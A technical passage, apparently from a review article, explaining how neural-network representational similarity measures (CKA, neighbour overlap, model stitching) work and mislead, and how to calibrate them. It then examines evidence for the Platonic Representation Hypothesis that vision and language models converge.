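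Huh and colleagues also proposed a cross between this measure and CKA, which they call centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the centered similarity matrices, and let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if input $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both networks, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Align}(K, L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \bar K_{ij} \bar L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\mathrm{Align}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K, K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L, L)}}.$$

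When $k$ grows to cover all the inputs, CKNNA becomes CKA. Replacing every product $\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$ with 1 reduces the formula to neighbour overlap, which only counts shared neighbours. CKNNA for A and B is 1 at $k=1$ and 0.5 at $k=2$. Gröger and colleagues use a slightly different formula that removes the non-neighbours before centering, which lowers the score at $k=2$ to 0.38.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) tested how much the choice of $k$ affects CKNNA. On one large dataset, scores rose steadily with $k$, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. So a comparison between models may still hold at a different $k$, even though the scores change.

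| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | Rotation, overall scale | 0.99 |
| CCA, mean square | Directions, all weighted equally | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | High-variance directions, weighted equally | Low-variance directions; linear maps that leave the same directions in place | 0.5 (99% threshold), 1 (90% threshold) |
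| RSA with ranks | The order of all distances | Any change that keeps this order | 0.5 |
| Procrustes, normalised | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation, overall scale | 0.9 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which inputs are the $k$ nearest | Exact distances, all inputs further away | 1 ($k=1$), 0.5 ($k=2$) |
| CKNNA | Similarities between neighbours | Pairs that are neighbours in neither network | 1 ($k=1$), 0.5 ($k=2$) |

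These scores are all correct, because A and B are nearly identical in their large distances but share only one feature out of two. Someone could therefore choose a standard measure to support calling the networks either nearly identical or half alike.

### Which kinds of agreement imply which

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, bring some order to this by asking what each measure needs to know about the distances. If no two distances within a network are exactly equal, then

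$$\text{same distances} \Rightarrow \text{same order of all distances} \Rightarrow \text{same ranking around each input} \Rightarrow \text{same neighbours}.$$

Each step discards information and adds none. The distances determine their own order, the ranking around the dog is the part of that order that involves the dog, and the dog's $k$ nearest neighbours are the first $k$ entries in that ranking. The steps can't be reversed, because you can know every item's nearest neighbour without knowing how far away it is or which item comes second.

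A CKA of exactly 1 is near the strong end of this chain because it requires all distances to be equal up to a common factor. A rank-based RSA of 1 requires only that the distances have the same order, and a neighbour overlap of 1 requires only the same neighbours. CCA is not part of the chain because it can be 1 even when the nearest neighbours have all changed, as happened when A's second neuron grew by a factor of four.

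Another measure, proposed by You and colleagues, compares networks by their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and the share of links that two trees have in common measures how similar their global structure is. The order of all distances determines the tree, but Shi and colleagues prove that neither the tree nor the neighbour sets can be derived from the other. The two still have much in common, because every tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, both trees link dog to cat and car to truck and differ only in the link that joins the animals to the vehicles, so they share two thirds of their links.

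These implications all hold for exact agreement but can fail when scores are merely high. For example, A and B have a CKA of 0.99, close to the perfect score that would guarantee identical neighbours, yet their overlap at $k=2$ is as low as it can be. Swapping distances of 6 and 6.3 barely lowers CKA but changes which point is the second neighbour.

CKA can also fall when the neighbours stay the same. Suppose network C is a copy of network A in which the dog and the cat are moved from a distance of 2 to a distance of 5, as are the car and the truck, while all the other distances stay the same. Three neurons are enough to produce these distances. Because 5 is still less than 6, the order of all six distances is unchanged, and so is every set of neighbours, for every $k$. Rank-based RSA between A and C is therefore 1, but CKA is only 0.86, below the 0.99 for A and B, whose neighbours differ.

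Such a monotone stretching, which changes distances but not their order, can lower CKA much further. Shi and colleagues study a family of stretchings that push all distances toward equality without ever changing their order. In the limit, CKA falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\bar K)^2}{\|\bar K\|_F^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) is the effective number of directions in which the inputs vary. For network A, PR is 1.22 and the limit is 0.64. For a thousand inputs that vary along about ten effective directions, the limit is 0.1, even though every input keeps the same neighbours.

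Two networks can differ by a stretching of this kind, by random scatter in individual distances, or by both. If the scatter has variance $\sigma^2$ and the centered distances have an overall variance of $\varsigma^2$, Shi and colleagues show that, for many inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{stretching alone}}}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\varsigma^2}}.$$

CKA is more sensitive to stretching than to slight scatter. Scatter a tenth as large as the overall spread lowers it by only half a percent. Neighbour overlap is unaffected by stretching that preserves the order of distances, but even slight scatter can change it if many inputs lie near the edge of the neighbourhood, where a small shift can replace one neighbour with another. A low CKA together with a high neighbour overlap therefore doesn't show that two networks organise their inputs differently on a large scale, because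 the order of all the distances might still be the same in both.

The training objective alone can produce such a difference, at least in theory. Shi and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which two networks learn from the same kind of matched pairs but with different contrastive objectives, of the kind used to train CLIP. With enough data, both networks learn the same order of distances, but one compresses the long distances relative to the other. In a simulation of this setting, the order of all distances among eight inputs matched in none of the 96 pairs of runs after $2^{28}$ training examples (about 268 million), and in 94 of them after $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion).

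Real networks did not follow the theory. The same researchers trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 images, and even the neighbours differed between the networks in all 64 pairs. After a simple linear adjustment of the distances, the best monotone stretching removed a median of only 15% of the remaining mismatch. Monotone stretching is therefore one possible reason for a low CKA, and researchers have to check for it in each case.

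### Model stitching: can one network use the other's activations?

All the measures above use only the two tables of activations. Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, also uses the networks themselves. Cut network A after some layer and keep the first part, $R_A$, which turns an input into activations. Cut network B in the same way and keep the second part, $T_B$, which turns activations into an output. Then join them with a small map $S$:

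$$F(x) = T_B\big(S(R_A(x))\big).$$

Both halves stay frozen, and only the stitching layer $S$ is trained. If the stitched network performs about as well as B did, the two representations count as functionally similar.

There are two ways to find $S$. Direct matching picks the linear map that brings A's activations closest to B's for the same inputs, ignoring the network's task. Task-loss matching trains $S$ by gradient descent so that the stitched network gives the right outputs. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both on pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some map is clearly necessary, because joining two ten-layer networks without one gave an average error (cross-entropy) of about 7, compared with 2.3 for assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Task-loss matching restored nearly all of the accuracy of ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer network.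 Direct matching did much worse, and at several layers the stitched network's performance collapsed.

Task-loss matching can improve a network's output while lowering CKA. Csiszárik and colleagues started with the map that best matched B's activations directly in one layer, then trained it further on the task. The stitched network performed better, but the CKA between the mapped activations and B's own went down. The second half of a network responds to some changes in its input and not to others, which the map can exploit but CKA doesn't measure. For example, rotating B's activations leaves CKA at 1 but will usually ruin the output unless something reverses the rotation.

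In the four-input example, whether stitching works depends on the task. If B's second half only has to tell animals from vehicles, A's activations work perfectly, even without a map. But suppose it has to tell large things from small ones by the sign of B's second neuron, which groups dog with truck and cat with car. No linear map can extract this grouping from A, so the stitched network gets at most three of the four inputs right. A nonlinear map could extract it by multiplying A's two neurons together, but then the map would be computing size itself, and its success would be little evidence that A represents size. Researchers usually keep the map linear for this reason.

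Even a linear map can do more than translate one layer's activations into another's. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers at different depths of small image networks. Accuracy was high when the layer supplying the activations came later in its network than the layer receiving them, even if the two were far apart. They suspect that the map produces activations that differ from the receiving layer's usual ones but happen to give similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) likewise found that task-loss matching can produce activations that perform well despite being far outside the receiving network's normal range. As a result, the method fails the basic test of matching each layer to its counterpart in another network. The paper recommends direct matching as a compromise because it accounts for both geometry and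 function.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a successful stitch need not mean that two representations encode similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, they successfully stitched together models with very different biases, models trained for different tasks on different kinds of data, and clustered random noise with networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or photographs. A likely reason is that the second half of a classifier only needs the members of each class to arrive in the right region. If the noise already forms separate clusters, a map can send each cluster to a region that yields the desired label, even though the clusters have nothing to do with digits.

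*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the problem to the fact that stitching tests only what happens downstream of the join, not which differences between inputs each network has already discarded upstream. For example, one network might recognise cats by their shape and another by their fur. On ordinary photographs, both would put cats in their own cluster, and a stitch between them could work well. An image of a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin would reveal the difference, but the usual test images contain nothing like it.

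## When does a similarity score mislead?

Stitching can succeed between networks that have little in common. The other measures can mislead too, often for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. The simplest such reason is layer size.

### Wide layers score high by default

Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.8, even though neither contains any information about the other.

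The trouble comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. If a layer has $d$ independent neurons with variance 1, each diagonal entry is about $d$, while the other entries scatter around zero with a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. When we multiply two unrelated Gram matrices cell by cell and add up the results, the off-diagonal products cancel out, but the $n$ diagonal cells still contribute about $d^2$ each. When we do the same with a matrix and itself, nothing cancels, and the roughly $n^2$ off-diagonal cells add another $d$ each. Therefore

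$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With $d = 4096$ and $n = 1024$, this is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as $d$ grows. In a very wide random layer, all inputs are about equally far apart, so any two such layers have nearly the same similarity matrix. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for layers of different widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, which simplifies to

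$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_1}{n+1+d_1} \cdot \frac{d_2}{n+1+d_2}}.$$

A language layer of 4,096 neurons and a vision layer of 1,024 would score 0.63 on 1,024 unrelated inputs.

These are idealised calculations, because they assume that every neuron varies independently and equally. Real layers have most of their variance in far fewer directions. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of one network's inputs:

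$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where PR is again the participation ratio, the effective number of directions. Two layers of 4,096 neurons with only 50 effective directions each would have a chance level of about 0.05, not 0.8. Width still matters in practice, though. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths from the same families on the same 1,024 pictures, and the score that chance could produce rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88).

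Width also inflates the score of related layers. In a model that Gröger and colleagues analyse, two layers share part of their signal, and CKA drifts toward 1 as the layers widen, whatever its true value. By the same arithmetic as above, at $d = 4096$ and $n = 1024$ a weakly related pair with a true CKA of 0.25 would score 0.85, and an unrelated pair would score 0.80. A study that reported both scores would seem to have found two close matches.

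Neuroscientists often run into this problem because brain scans yield many measurements for few pictures. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with the brain responses of three people to 720 pictures. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and the left fusiform face area had 112. Under the idealised formula, this difference alone would make the visual cortex score twice as high as the face area against the same network layer. When the researchers shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures, standard CKA barely fell.

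The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Let $\mathring{K}$ and $\mathring{L}$ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Debiased CKA uses the ordinary CKA formula but replaces each HSIC with

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring{K}\mathring{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathring{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathring{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathring{K}\mathring{L}\mathbf{1}\right].$$

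The first term compares the two networks on pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the centering. Le Song and colleagues derived this estimator, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to CKA in an updated version of their paper. The result can be slightly negative. Shi and colleagues prove that it averages exactly zero over all shuffles, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. On the brain data, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random responses and slightly positive for the true pairing. It also recovered the pattern, known from earlier work, that early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

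Other measures respond to width in their own ways. Gröger and colleagues applied them to unrelated random data:

| Measure | Score for unrelated data as the layers widen |
|---|---|
| Standard CKA | Rises toward 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rises |
| CCA, mean correlation | Peaks when $d$ is close to $n$, then falls |
| SVCCA | Hardly changes |
| RSA with ranks | Stays near 0 |
| Neighbour overlap | Stays close to $k/(n-1)$ |

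RSA escapes the problem because it never uses the diagonal and, as a correlation, subtracts the average before comparing.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score in a different way. A model with 40 layers and one with 24 offer 960 pairs. Even if the models are unrelated, some of these pairs will score above average by luck, and more pairs mean more luck. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ unrelated pairs is at most

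$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much it fluctuates, and $C$ is a constant. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 pairs (from two models with 12 layers each) would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 960 about 3.1.

Searching many pairs of layers for the highest similarity score raises the score expected by chance, by an amount that depends on how much chance scores fluctuate. For neighbour overlap with ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.010 and the standard deviation is roughly 0.001, if we treat the inputs as independent. Searching 960 pairs would then raise the chance score to only about 0.013. The real increase is probably smaller still, because adjacent layers resemble each other, so the 960 pairs are not independent attempts.

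Searching across layers for the highest score is more misleading with standard CKA. Each layer's chance level depends on its effective number of dimensions, so the maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level.

### A few inputs can decide the score

CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, and debiasing does not change this. The weighting hides low-variance features and lets one group of inputs, or even one input, dominate the score if its representations are far enough from the rest.

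Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far the score can fall. Take a centered layer $X$ and make a copy in which a group $S$, containing a share $\rho$ of the inputs, moves a long way in one direction while everything else stays put. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x}\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

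This happens because almost all the variance in the copy now lies along one direction, which only separates $S$ from the other inputs. CKA therefore measures only how prominent that distinction was in the original. If $S$ is a single ordinary input out of 10,000 and the layer has ten effective directions, CKA approaches about 0.0003 as that input moves away, even though the other 9,999 have not moved. The input does have to move far, since by the same algebra CKA is still about 0.7 when the input is 56 times as far from the mean as a typical one.

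Moving a larger group of points can lower CKA over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in a 1,000-dimensional space, then moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement of points within each cube did not change, and the two groups remained easy to separate, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. RBF CKA also fell, unless its bandwidth was narrow. They then moved the representations of a whole class of images in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. The same linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered representations with over 90% accuracy, but the CKA between them dropped to nearly zero.

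They also showed that one can choose the scores in advance. They retrained a network to keep its outputs while matching the CKA between its layers to a target table, and chose tables that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin. The resulting scores reproduced the pictures fairly closely, and accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed at or above 85.3%. When they instead trained the network to make all its layers look alike, part of one class moved away from everything else, as the theorem would suggest.

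Davari and colleagues concede that such changes may never occur in many applications, but extreme inputs do arise without anyone planting them. Earlier work had found that in very deep or wide image networks, long runs of consecutive layers have a CKA close to 1 with each other. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small set of images, called dominant datapoints. Some of these images lay orders of magnitude further along the main direction than the median image. The dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights.

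The same few images thus made layers within a network look nearly identical and the two networks look very different. When the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of the images, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. They had used the debiased estimator throughout, so debiasing does not prevent this. Other kernels, including one that ignores the length of the activation vectors, made the blocks fainter but did not remove them.

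A representation can also score high while lacking information found in the one it is compared with. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from noise and adjusted it step by step to make it as similar as possible to recordings from monkey brains, testing along the way whether a simple classifier could read off the information the monkey needed for its task. In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The optimised noise reached a CKA close to 1 with the recordings, but it still revealed less than the recordings about which of the two the monkey was attending to.

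The score at which the noise carried most of the task information varied widely. For one set of recordings, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For a Procrustes score based on angles, it was about 0.5 on one set of recordings and 0.8 on another. A general rule such as "above 0.8 is good" is therefore unreliable. Cloos and colleagues also optimised two measures at once to see which combinations of scores were possible. On their data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Noise optimised to score highly is a harsher test than a comparison of two networks that learned from real data, so these results show what a score cannot guarantee, but not how often it misleads in practice.

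### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can have a CKA of exactly 1 without having learned anything. This happens if each network only applies its own rotation to the vector of pixel values in an image, because both then preserve the distances between the raw images. A high score can therefore come from structure in the dataset, which networks can inherit without any training.

Davari and colleagues give a less extreme case. They compared an image network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one that was not trained at all. In the early layers, the random-label and untrained networks both had high CKA with the normal network, although the three networks' filters looked completely different. Much of this similarity is probably due to early layers still being close to the pixels. Width bias may also contribute, since these layers produce many activations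 per image.

Gröger and colleagues cite a correction by Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), who use regression to remove the effects of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA. A text model and an image model don't receive the same input, so the same pixel distances can't shape both representations, but paired data can cause a subtler version of the problem. If the black-and-white photographs in a collection tend to have dates in their captions, for example, a vision model that responded only to colour and a language model that responded only to digits would group the items similarly because of how the captions were written.

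The choice of inputs also determines which features have high variance. If networks A and B from the dog, cat, car and truck example received a large dataset of only animals, their first neurons would be constant. Centering would set them to zero, so the score would depend only on the second neurons. If these were still uncorrelated, CKA would be 0 instead of 0.99.

Unusual inputs can lower a score too. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) altered 10% of the images in a test set and compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks agreed less on the altered images than on the originals. A low score on unfamiliar inputs may therefore be weak evidence of how similarly two networks represent familiar ones.

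Even random samples from one dataset can give different scores if they are too small. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested each version of CKA on 500 random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth still varied slightly more with 30,000. Measures that give more weight to close neighbours, as this one does, depend more on exactly which images are in the set.

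### Neighbour measures have weak points too

Neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to width, but its meaning changes with $k$ and the number of inputs, $n$. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, and two networks may agree on the closest 1% without agreeing on the closest 0.01%. Shi and colleagues draw a boundary around each input that encloses its $k$ nearest neighbours. One network's neighbour drops out of the other's list when the other network places it outside the boundary. They prove that the expected loss of overlap is essentially the expected number of such crossings. Adding inputs while keeping $k$ fixed pulls the boundary inward, so the comparison depends on finer differences in distance. Keeping $k/n$ fixed avoids this and keeps the chance level nearly the same.

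Outliers do little harm as long as the neighbours come from true distances. Suppose a network places 20 of 1,000 inputs a hundred times further out, in random directions. These 20 get new neighbours and drop out of the other inputs' neighbour lists, but the remaining entries in those lists stay the same, so the overlap between the old and new versions at $k = 10$ is still about 0.96. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) used a test of this kind, with 98% of the points unchanged. For measures that use only the order of similarities, the paper also proves limits on the damage that depend only on the share of outliers.

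The 20 outliers would, however, make the overlap collapse if a program picked neighbours by their raw inner product, which is faster to compute than distance. An inner product grows with the length of the vectors, so a very long vector scores as similar to everything on its side of the origin. Each ordinary input would have a positive inner product with about half of the outliers. Those ten or so would fill nearly all ten places in its list, even though the other 980 inputs had not moved.

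Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents this, because the squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y} \rangle$, so the inner product gives the same order as the distance. Shi and colleagues do this before computing their scores. Scaling discards the lengths, so distances between the original vectors are a better choice for researchers who consider length meaningful.

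### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiased CKA corrects one measure for one fault. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for chance that works with any measure and also covers the search for the best layers. It goes as follows:

1. Decide on the final statistic, for example the highest neighbour overlap over all pairs of layers, and compute it for the true pairing. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
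2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture gets a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers, recompute every layer pair, and take the maximum again.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times with new shuffles.
4. Sort the shuffled results together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and take the value below which about 95% of them lie as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
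5. Rescale the observed result so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

The p-value is the share of the 201 values, including $T_{\text{obs}}$ itself, that are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$. With 200 shuffles, it cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

In the idealised example of two wide layers with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was 0.85 and the chance level was 0.80. Rescaling recovers the true value, $(0.85 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = 0.25$. The correction is usually small for neighbour overlap. For example, a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 becomes 0.15.

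If we instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest score, about 48 of 960 unrelated pairs would exceed their own 5% thresholds by chance, and we would pick one of them. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that scores calibrated this way still rise with network depth. On vision and language models, their own method removed most of the rise in CKA with model capability but preserved the rise in neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues argue, however, that calibrating a maximum can itself reverse such a trend.

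Shuffling takes little compute for most measures because it only reorders the rows and columns of an existing similarity matrix. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of one layer pair take 20 milliseconds for linear CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap on a single graphics card. On simulated data, their calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA.

The test assumes that, if the models were unrelated, any pairing would be as likely as any other. That assumption fails when inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video. The shuffling must then account for the groups, for instance by exchanging whole videos.

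A positive calibrated score means that the true pairing produces more agreement than random pairings do, so the two models have some relationship. This is a weak requirement, and all 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested met it with both CKA and neighbour overlap. The score also doesn't identify the source of the relationship. The two networks that only rotate pixels would get a perfect score, because shuffling also destroys the agreement that comes from the images themselves.

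The test also doesn't measure how fine-grained the shared structure is. Suppose the example of networks A and B had 1,000 inputs, with the same shared high-variance feature and unrelated low-variance features. Shuffled pairings would have an average CKA of about 0.001, so calibration would leave the score at 0.99.

Restricting the shuffle can test for agreement beyond the categories themselves. If we swap animals only with animals and vehicles only with vehicles, the shuffled pairings keep the agreement about the two categories, and their CKA is also about 0.99. The true pairing scores no higher, so the calibrated score drops to 0. A calibrated score above 0 under this shuffle would have to come from agreement about distinctions within the categories.

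### A procedure for a defensible comparison

1. State the claim first, and fix the measure, the inputs and the rule for choosing layers before looking at any scores.
2. Choose inputs that vary in the respect the claim is about. Check that the score is stable across random subsets of them.
3. Look for inputs with extremely long activation vectors and for a single direction that holds most of the variance. Repeat the comparison without the most extreme 1% and 10% of the inputs.
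4. Use debiased CKA together with a neighbour measure at several values of $k$, and report $k/n$. Adding Procrustes makes sense because, according to Klabunde and colleagues, it tracked changes in what networks do better than CKA did in the tests by Ding and colleagues.
5. Calibrate the final statistic, including any search over layers, and publish the raw score and the threshold next to the calibrated score.
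6. Run the same comparison on untrained networks and on simple features of the inputs, such as average colour and caption length. Only agreement beyond what these produce can count as learned.
7. Shuffle within categories to find out whether the agreement goes beyond the obvious groups.
8. Compute the same score for two good models of the same modality on the same inputs. A cross-modal score of 0.15 means one thing if two vision models reach 0.2 and another if they reach 0.8.

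## Why did researchers come to think that vision and language models converge?

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) got a language model trained only on text to describe photographs by connecting it to a vision encoder with a linear map. They froze the weights of the language model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and of several vision encoders, and trained only the map, using about three million captioned images. The map turns an encoder's output into a series of vectors that GPT-J receives in place of word vectors, and GPT-J then continues the text "A picture of". This is model stitching between a vision model and a language model.

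The encoders differed in how much language their training used. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels. NF-ResNet learned to sort photographs into classes that come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words, and CLIP learned from full captions.

| Vision encoder | Caption score | Right animal named | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-J alone) | – | – | 37.0% |
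| NF-ResNet, untrained | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

The caption score is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used for the same picture. BEIT scores far higher than an untrained encoder, so the linear map alone can't explain the result. But the information that carries over from BEIT is coarse. With BEIT's vectors, GPT-J usually got the animal wrong, though it tended to name a related one. On a similarity scale based on distance in WordNet, the mistaken animals scored 0.8 on average, as high as the mistakes made with CLIP, while random words score about 0.4. When GPT-J answered questions about images, it did worse with BEIT's vectors than with no image.

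When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained on class labels, the caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. Much of the success therefore depended on word-like categories that the vision encoder had learned from labels. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) extended the approach to both directions, using linear layers to map images into a frozen language model and text into the space of a frozen vision model.

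### Encoders that had never met

Training a map on millions of captions could create some of the similarity it is meant to measure. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured similarity without training a map. On 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, DINOv2 and a sentence encoder had a CKA of 0.72. Shuffling a fifth of the image-caption pairs lowered it to 0.46, and shuffling all of them lowered it to 0.01. CKA's bias toward high scores in wide layers can't explain a gap that large.

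They then tried to match shuffled captions to their photographs. Given 320 known pairs and 500 more photographs with shuffled captions, a program searched for the caption order that gave the highest CKA. With DINOv2, it matched 66% of the captions correctly, compared with 0.2% for a random order and 97% for CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. In a version of the test with randomly chosen known pairs, dividing each neuron's output by its standard deviation raised accuracy from 49% to 57%. This gives more weight to neurons with low variance, so the two models apparently share some distinctions that ordinary CKA would barely register.

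These results come from sentence encoders, which are language models with extra training on pairs of sentences. Maniparambil and colleagues left out GPT-style models because getting one vector per sentence from them isn't straightforward.

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, covered such models by comparing concepts instead of single pictures. For each concept, such as a drinking fountain, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many images and a language model's vectors for the name over many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of the concepts to fit a Procrustes rotation from the vision space to the language space. They then applied the rotation to the remaining concepts and looked for the right name for each among the 79,059 words and phrases in the language space.

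For the best pair of models, the right name was among the nearest 100 for 64% of the concepts, among the nearest ten for about a third, and in first place for about one in twenty. A baseline that used only word length and frequency placed the right name among the nearest 100 for 0.6% of the concepts. Li and colleagues describe the nearest 100 names as roughly a coarse semantic class, so here too the agreement is strongest at a coarse level. Precision rose steadily with the size of the language model and less with the size of the vision model. It was lower for ambiguous words, at 25% for names with four or more meanings compared with 57% for names with one. Every attempt to find the mapping without known pairs failed.

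### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues generalized from findings like these. They proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities, "are converging to a shared ...". By reality they mean the joint distribution of the events in the world that produce the data. On this view, images and texts are two projections of these events, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and a network that models its own projection well enough should recover the structure behind it.

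Their first experiment compared 78 vision models with each other. For each pair of models, they measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped, using 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset. They judged a model's competence by how many of 19 classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result. Models that solved more tasks were more aligned with each other, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

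Sixty of the 78 models were ResNets trained with contrastive objectives, most of them on datasets that included synthetic images. A model trained on artificial patterns will be poor at recognising real objects, and it will also differ from a model trained on other artificial patterns. Some of the trend may therefore come from the training data, which affects both how competent the models are and how similar they are to each other.

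The cross-modal experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, again with ten neighbours. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their language-modelling score was 1 minus the bits they needed per byte of text, so better predictors scored higher. The vision models were transformers trained by classification, by reconstructing hidden patches, by DINOv2's method or from captions. Overlap rose roughly linearly with the language-modelling score, and better vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP's lead in alignment over the other vision models shrank after it was fine-tuned on image classification.

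The highest score was 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment. Later studies have tested the result on larger datasets and against stricter baselines.

The trend also depends on how the researchers measured it. They averaged each caption's token vectors, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They cut off extreme activations and kept the best-scoring pair of layers. They had started with CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even between models of the same modality. They switched to neighbour overlap, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. With CKNNA, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of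 neighbours.

This is a sensible reason to prefer a local measure, but evidence from a local measure supports a weaker claim. Shi and colleagues point out that in the idealised version of the hypothesis, models agree on all distances, while neighbour overlap tests one of the weakest kinds of agreement. A model of reality that gets the neighbours right but the large-scale arrangement wrong would still pass.

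Two further results fit the hypothesis. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This is weak support, since we would expect a generally better model to score higher on everything. The second result is more informative. Huh and colleagues took a dataset of images with very long descriptions and had a language model summarise the descriptions at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment, as we would expect if captions limit alignment by leaving things out.

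### Why would convergence happen?

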